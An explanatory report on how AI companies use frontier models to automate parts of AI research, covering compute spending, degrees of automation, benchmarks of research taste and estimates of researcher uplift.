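# Using frontier AI to build the next generation of AI, and what this would tell us about AGI

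## What would it mean for an AI system to help build its successor?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the tools it uses. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these systems and now use their own models to help build the next ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier. Writing code is only part of AI research, which covers all the work of making better models, from choosing ideas to running experiments and training.

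Some people think a company's use of AI to build its successor can show whether the company has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI on systems "generally smarter than humans" and Google DeepMind on AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Whichever definition is used, what we can infer about a company's AI from the company's behaviour depends on how companies make models and where AI fits into that work.

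### How a frontier model is made

The core of a frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts step by step to improve the network's output. In pre-training, the program adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, engineers make this predictor useful by training it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to success.

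That describes what happens to the model but leaves out most of what the staff do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty of the staff's tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague for tracking automation. Epoch AI sorts the tasks on its list into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

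Suppose that a team has found a new post-training recipe that made a small model better at programming. Somebody must decide whether to try the recipe on a large model, which will cost far more and tie up machines that other teams want. Epoch AI counts this among the tasks that call for "taste". Research taste is judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing, and people disagree about how soon AI will have it. If the larger trial goes ahead, an engineer specifies which model to train, on what data, and what to compare it with. The team then writes the code for the experiment and creates the tasks on which the model will practise. During the trial, someone monitors the run and fixes problems as they emerge. Afterwards, the team analyses whether a better score came from the recipe or from some accident of the set-up. Finally, someone summarises the main findings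 in a memo, which the team uses to decide what to do next.

Most ideas fail somewhere along this route, and an idea counts only if it reaches one of OpenAI's core training runs. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use AI, stresses that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Faster coding therefore helps only as far as the other steps keep pace.

OpenAI has adopted the six phases to classify what its own AI systems do, so the phases are starting to become a common vocabulary. The phases are still a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming, and they describe how people work. Epoch AI itself notes that AI systems might not need to write memos if they can share their findings in other ways, and that AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all.

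### What the computing power goes on

Every phase depends on computing power, or "compute", which a company uses in three main ways. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Such runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers use experimental compute for trial runs beforehand. Inference compute is used to run the trained model, both for customers and for the company's own researchers.

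Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only around a tenth of that paying for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to experiments in a broad sense, including small-scale tests, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that were never released. The $5 billion excludes inference, which cost another $1.8 billion.

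This is an outsider's estimate that draws on different sources for the totals and for the cost of the final runs. The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were still projections. Epoch AI also had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread part of its research costs. It estimated the cost of the final runs from the hardware. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The highest cost under these assumptions is about nine times the lowest, but even the highest, a little under $1.2 billion, is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

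The 90% figure is also history by now. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's projected research compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* has the company committed to roughly $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026. Neither total comes with a new split between experiments and final runs. The nearest thing to one concerns two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set them beside OpenAI:

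| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only roughly. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or wait for someone to debug them, so experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Still, the estimates would have to be far off for final runs to account for most of the spending at any of the three companies.

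Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, though it called the result somewhat speculative. It derived the inference figure from the company's revenue and profit margin, so the figure captures the cost of serving customers and would exclude AI systems used by Anthropic's own researchers.

That omission matters more as AI does more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the three uses of compute as separate inputs to progress. In its model, experimental compute and inference compute both go into finding better algorithms, and training compute then turns those algorithms into a more capable AI model. An AI system that does research thus uses inference compute whenever it runs, and experimental compute whenever it tests an idea.

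### Four degrees of help

"AI is building AI" can mean anything from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a data centre with nobody in charge of it. Four degrees are worth distinguishing, based on how much a person still has to decide.

At the lowest level of involvement, AI is a tool that speeds up a person's work. The researcher writes the experiment, and a model completes lines of code, explains an error message or tidies up the memo. The natural measure is uplift, which is how many times as much work people produce with AI as without it.

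The next case is an agent, a model that carries out an assigned task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. Someone still picks the task and judges the result. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an example, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

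A system that runs whole projects would take over many of those judgements. A person would supply the question, and the system would choose the experiments, abandon the ones that lead nowhere and report a finding. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is roughly this kind of system, an "automated AI researcher" working under human supervision.

In the most extreme case, a system builds its successor unaided through all six phases, including deciding. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense. Cunningham and colleagues rightly complain that the term has no settled meaning, since some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most tools ever made. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to "aligned, full RSI".

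The phases overlap in practice, because a system can be far along in one and have made no progress in another. Epoch AI's list allows for this by rating each task separately, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the person makes a high-level request, then supervises and approves the work. A company might reach 5 on watching training runs but stay at 1 on deciding what to train, and it would still be far from having a system that builds its successor.

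Even the highest degree does not guarantee that the company would let AI do the work or that progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from "automatability", where AI could make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs after AI reached that point. A system might also design its successor without help but find each further improvement harder than the last. Full automation therefore does not guarantee what the same economists call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of researchers and computing power stops growing.

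### Inside the company and outside it

All this work happens on the company's own machines, often with models the public has not seen. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders also have access. Stix and colleagues define it more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Release means giving access to people outside the company, either everyone or selected users.

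A model nearly always exists inside the company before it is released, and staff can use it while the company is still testing it, preparing safeguards or deciding whether to release it. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected that a growing number of systems would stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they were in use.

The version that staff use may also differ from the one on sale. Stix and colleagues list three differences: its safeguards and permissions, who has privileged access to it, and the high-value purposes the company uses it for, chiefly AI research. A customer may get a model that refuses certain requests and cannot access the company's systems, while a researcher at the company has the same model, or a later one, edit the code that will train the next.

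### The argument from ordinary behaviour

The inference from a company's conduct to what it owns runs as follows.

1. An AGI could do AI research.
2. Its owner would gain most by using it for that.
3. So the arrival of an AGI would show in how its owner uses it.
4. So a company that behaves ordinarily has no AGI.

The opening claim, about ability, nearly follows from the definition of AGI, because AI research is intellectual work and an AGI matches people at most intellectual work. The claim about gain rests on compounding. An AGI that sold legal advice would earn fees, whereas one that improved AI would produce a better AGI, which could improve AI further. This idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Stix and colleagues apply it to competition between AI companies. They argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the first company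 to automate them could pull further and further ahead, and might reduce outside access to its models to protect its lead.

By this argument, the owner of an AGI would switch its chips to research, keep the best model for its own staff, and lose interest in products that earn a little money but use a lot of inference compute. People who accept the earlier steps therefore conclude that a company still selling subscriptions, launching apps and recruiting engineers does not have AGI.

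Their opponents reply that product and release decisions depend on safety, cost, law and competition, so they do not show what a company's best model can do. On this view, a company could have an AGI and keep selling subscriptions, or withhold a model that is far from AGI.

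## Which parts of AI research can current systems do?

The argument from ordinary behaviour assumes that an AGI could do AI research. Current systems already do a good deal of it. They do best when a person has set the goal and a computer can check the result, and they become less reliable the more they have to decide for themselves.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. They can watch their own researchers at work, which outsiders mostly cannot, but they are evaluating products they sell. Outsiders have mostly tested research taste, with conflicting results.

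### Work with a fixed goal

Anthropic tests each new version of its model Claude that it releases by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, so the test is a small experimental loop in which someone else has chosen the goal and the measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

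This result doesn't show that Claude can make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster, because the possible gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is. Engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from code that runs on thousands of expensive chips. The test is more reliable for comparing models with each other than with people, because the models all start from the same code, while Anthropic gives no figure for how far a person would get in a week.

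Public tests of well-defined work show similar progress. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. That length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could only say "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for late 2026, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

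Because everyday work at an AI company is messier than a benchmark, Anthropic also grades the sessions in which its staff use Claude Code, its coding agent. A separate Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The hardest category is open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

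In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

The 76% success rate is uncertain for two reasons. First, the judge belongs to the same family of models as the agent, so it might miss the same mistakes. Second, staff choose what to give Claude. If they have learned which problems suit it, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the model. If they now trust it with harder problems, the rate would understate the improvement. Neither effect seems likely to account for all of a 50-point rise in six months, but the exact figure is less certain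 than the fact that the rate rose.

Code that works can still be hard for the next engineer to understand. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Claude also reviews proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic ran this review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat website.

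### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI's definition of its "automated research intern" includes human direction, so an agent that often needs steering through a day's work can still meet it. In practice, agents have needed a lot of direction. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task its researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, whether the agent succeeded, and whether someone had to step in. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

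OpenAI published newer figures in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. These count how often agents finished a task with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
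| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. They still failed to finish most tasks in either band without help. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the models. It also updated its method for this comparison, so these percentages can't safely be combined with the intervention figures from September.

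The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for its users. One plausible reason is that monitoring mainly requires noticing that something has gone wrong, while serving code has to be correct and fast on many machines at once.

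The 25% is compatible with AI writing most of the code at these companies, because an agent can write nearly every line of a program and still need a person to point out the mistake that stops it working. Work therefore looks much more automated when measured by lines of code than by finished tasks.

Agents also seem to be good at troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. This doesn't measure how good the agents' advice was, but researchers could still ask colleagues for help and did so less often.

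### A whole project

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which agents based on Claude ran a research project from start to finish. The agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The study had a clear scale for success. At the bottom was the performance of the weak supervisor on its own, and at the top was that of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of this gap that it recovers:

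share recovered = (result − bottom) / (top − bottom)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak supervisor recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves, and shared findings as they worked in parallel. Together they used 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked forty-hour weeks, they spent about 80 hours between them, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. That weakens the result as a comparison of skill, but the extra time matters less to a company deciding how to get research done, since $18,000 is a small sum for a frontier developer and the agents can work in parallel.

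A bigger limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Research on small models is only useful to a developer if it carries over to large ones, and the agents may have found methods that depended on quirks of the models or data in the study. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This was a substantial contribution, because a rubric turns a vague question into a score that an agent can keep trying to improve, as Claude does when it speeds up training code.

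### Choosing the next step

A researcher makes many smaller decisions during a project, such as which fault to investigate first or when to abandon an explanation. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that led the session astray before it recovered. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the AI's next step or the researcher's was better.

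Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine points.

These percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of looking better. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

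A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and a share *p* are detours. If Claude wins on 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves, its overall rate is 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*), which passes 50% only when *p* is above about 68%. Researchers would have to go astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions for Claude's choices to be better overall. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, but it is hard to believe that experienced researchers do that badly.

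The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's choice with a guess at the result of Claude's.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. It is meant to measure the part of research taste that goes into designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, separately from coding skill. The model under test therefore describes an experiment in words instead of writing code, and a second AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, implements it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next.

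The eight tasks include curating data for pre-training and fine-tuning existing models. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and had at least two attempt each task under the same limits. The experts used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The models were judged against the best human attempt on each task.

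Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much experimental compute it saves:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed / chip-hours the model needed

Both figures refer to reaching the same score, the worse of the two final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score the model passed after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model instead takes all 40 hours to reach a score the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 0.25.

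Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was therefore probably better than the best expert at these tasks, but it is unclear by how much. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. For the leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's score, because a few tasks can change a score a lot.

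The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, measured by how far a model's final result gets from a naive solution towards the expert's, or beyond it. So the recent jump is mostly in how quickly models reach a good result. Speed is still valuable to a company with limited chips. Models also cost less than experts, with an average of $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5 against $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

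The models rarely did anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' solutions by how much they changed existing methods. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known components, and some substantially altered a component. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% altered a component. Forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention, so this result doesn't show whether AI is less inventive than people.

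Experts did show better judgement about which results to believe. A training run can come out slightly better or worse by luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured this random variation and later ignored any improvement that didn't exceed it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. This carelessness does little harm on a small task, but it could be expensive if a company scaled up a lucky result.

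The tasks also give models an unusual advantage by providing a quick, reliable score. In frontier research, people often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the score. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts had worked with the score available. Still, both multipliers fell by more than half, as we would expect if the models rely heavily on feedback.

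### Judging proposals

Models do much worse when they have to judge research that nobody has carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

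At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers shared the preference 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% on judgements that the scorer felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

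The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time. The margin of error was about ten points either way, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more compute to think, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with taste. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to limit the effect. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, removing it raised accuracy by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs out of 92. Better prompting might therefore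 close part of the gap.

Greater general ability has not closed this gap. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts on the four TasteVal tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn also tried withholding the score. On TASTE it did about as well as chance. Both tests are meant to measure research taste, but TasteVal grades a model on the measured results its experiments lead to, while TASTE grades it on whether it agrees with experts.

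The TASTE proposals were never carried out, so we don't know which would have succeeded. When a model disagrees with the researchers' label, either might be wrong. The researchers initially disagreed with each other, which shows how uncertain such judgements are. But this uncertainty can't fully explain the models' disagreement with the labels, because the benchmark contains the cases on which researchers agreed most. A model with good judgement would probably share more of their preferences.

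The other big difference is that TasteVal lets a model try an idea, see the score and adjust, whereas TASTE gives it no results to learn from. A model could be good at making progress by trial and error but poor at judging in advance which project deserves the effort.

Other evidence supports this explanation. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, predict the outcomes and rank the experiments before any were run. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models audited the results. The auditors judged 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, and judged that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. The six models therefore proposed many worthwhile experiments, but their rankings added little. A model's first choice matched the auditors'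 favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that it did better than the first experiment the model had listed. Because AI models judged which experiments were valuable, this is weaker evidence than a measured score.

Models also seem to be improving slowly at predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier ones. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, future models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030, a much slower pace than a compute multiplier that doubles every three months.

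How much this weakness matters depends on the consequences of being wrong. If an experiment takes an hour on one chip, a company can let an agent try dozens of ideas and keep whatever works, but it can't do that with a final training run. Deciding whether to scale up a promising recipe requires foresight, which is closer to what TASTE measures than to what TasteVal measures.

AI systems can struggle with the details of a research proposal as well as with the choice of direction. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them propose new work in four fields, and scored how closely their more than 90,000 proposals matched papers people published in 2026. The proposals often matched the directions that a field went on to pursue, but rarely the concrete approaches. Popular directions may be fairly easy to predict from what people are already publishing.

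A good idea could also score badly on such a test because nobody else had thought of it. *IdeaTaste* includes a partial check on this, in which experts compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so those ideas were probably weak rather than missed opportunities. These ratings are again expert opinions about proposals that nobody has tried.

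### Deciding what to work on

Deciding what to work on seems to be the least automated part of AI research. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring as well as in code. But high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the text that agents produced.

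Anthropic describes a similar division of labour and thinks people still have the advantage in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

However, the planning figure is weak evidence about what agents can do. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while its code takes thousands of lines, so planning would produce little text even if agents did all of it. The figure also reflects what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may keep the big decisions because agents make them badly, because researchers enjoy making them, or because the company wants a person to be responsible for how it uses its compute.

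## How much faster does AI progress become, and can the gain compound?

AI companies now produce far more code per engineer than they did two years ago, but the pace at which their models improve has not risen nearly as much. People who talk about AI "accelerating" research often mix up three quantities. Activity is the amount of code, experiments and agent time. Productivity is how much useful research each person gets done, and uplift is the factor by which AI raises it. The pace of progress is how quickly the models improve. A large rise in activity usually means a smaller rise in productivity and an even smaller rise in the pace of progress.

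### Code, agents and money

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's codebase per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much. Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code, up from a few per cent before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The 80% figure is an even weaker measure of speed, because an engineer who spent as long instructing and checking Claude as they used to spend typing would raise Claude's share without saving any time.

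Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put this work off, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. As recently as May, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running in parallel, some of them launched by other agents. Those agents may duplicate each other's work, pursue a mistake for hours or produce something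 that a researcher then throws away. The figure is therefore much better evidence of how heavily OpenAI uses agents than of how much research they complete.

Spending has risen even faster. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August, and OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 for October. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used over $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day by November. These figures are based on the prices an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. The median may have quadrupled because agents became much more useful, but researchers may also have started giving them less important work or switched to more expensive models.

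The number of experiments that each OpenAI experimenter runs also reached a record in August. But OpenAI had much more computing power by then than in January 2025, when it started counting, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to completed work, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a striking change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets done.

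### What researchers gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the optional clean-up that inflates the code figures. Even so, it expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

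Outsiders have been more sceptical of such surveys. In an earlier Anthropic survey, from November 2025, heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. METR's Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan, suspected that these numbers were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people estimate their uplift.

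That research includes a randomised trial from early 2025. METR took real tasks from experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The result is out of date as a measurement of AI, since the developers used models from before the rise of autonomous coding agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. However, part of the error came from inexperience with AI tools, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience with them.

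METR has struggled to repeat the trial because developers have become so unwilling to work without AI. This suggests that they find it useful, but it removes the comparison group needed to measure how useful AI is. METR (2026) instead surveyed technical workers in May, and they reported uplifts of between 1.4 and 2. METR tried to separate "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, from "value", how much the worker, their team or their managers would care about the results. The two can differ a lot. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of five hours is 30 times faster at making it, but they haven't gained five hours' worth of value if they would never have spent five hours on it.

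In a newer experiment, METR avoided the shortage of people willing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

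The 1.8 is the gain from a better model, so the uplift compared with no AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helped. But models do best at tasks like making code run faster. The pilot is therefore less useful for estimating uplift across a whole research job than for showing that newer models still make a large difference to people who already have good ones.

### From eight times the code to perhaps 2.5 times the research

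Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, took another approach and asked how much more research Anthropic's staff must be producing if they write eight times as much code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, but the argument makes clear what we can and can't conclude from the eightfold figure.

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which research needs both code and everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If AI helps only with the code, then

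uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent on coding before AI)

With half of a researcher's time on coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute than assumed. If code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would move time away from coding, so coding must have become about 23 times faster for them to reach eight times the output. That would free up a lot of time for thinking, and the uplift comes to 2.75. If code is instead a good substitute for thinking, perhaps because researchers can try everything rather than work out what to try, they would spend nearly all their time coding. A speed-up of about 4 would then be enough to explain the eightfold output, and the uplift is 3.07.

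The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is similarly verbose, the real increase at Anthropic might be 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also produce code they barely need, which at METR has included a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

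Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code output at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times, while the newer models didn't seem much wordier than earlier ones. The estimate may also be too low, because it counts only AI's help with code. If AI made the other work just 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone.

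An uplift of 2 to 3 at Anthropic in mid-2026 seems most plausible, but nobody has measured it directly. This is lower than the 4 that staff reported and higher than the figure in METR's survey of technical workers, as we might expect at a company with early access to the best models.

### Why the gain shrinks on the way to progress

Suppose that AI makes 80% of a researcher's work 8 times faster and doesn't help with the other 20%. A project that used to take ten hours now takes two hours for the part without AI and one hour for the rest:

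increase in output = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/8) = 3.3

The work AI can't speed up now takes up two-thirds of the researcher's time, up from a fifth. Further improvements in AI will help less and less unless it learns to do that work too. Even if AI finished its 80% of the original work instantly, output could only reach 5 times the original level. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and become the bottlenecks.

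The example is a little pessimistic because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, and at Anthropic the mix has evidently changed. If researchers there used to spend half their time coding, and each line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, faster coding could at most double their code output. Their output has grown eightfold, so they must be finding ways to use more code with each hour of other work.

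Computing power reduces the gain further. Experiments need chips as well as people, and faster researchers don't make a chip any faster. Suppose that labour has a one-third weight in research and compute has the rest:

research effort = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

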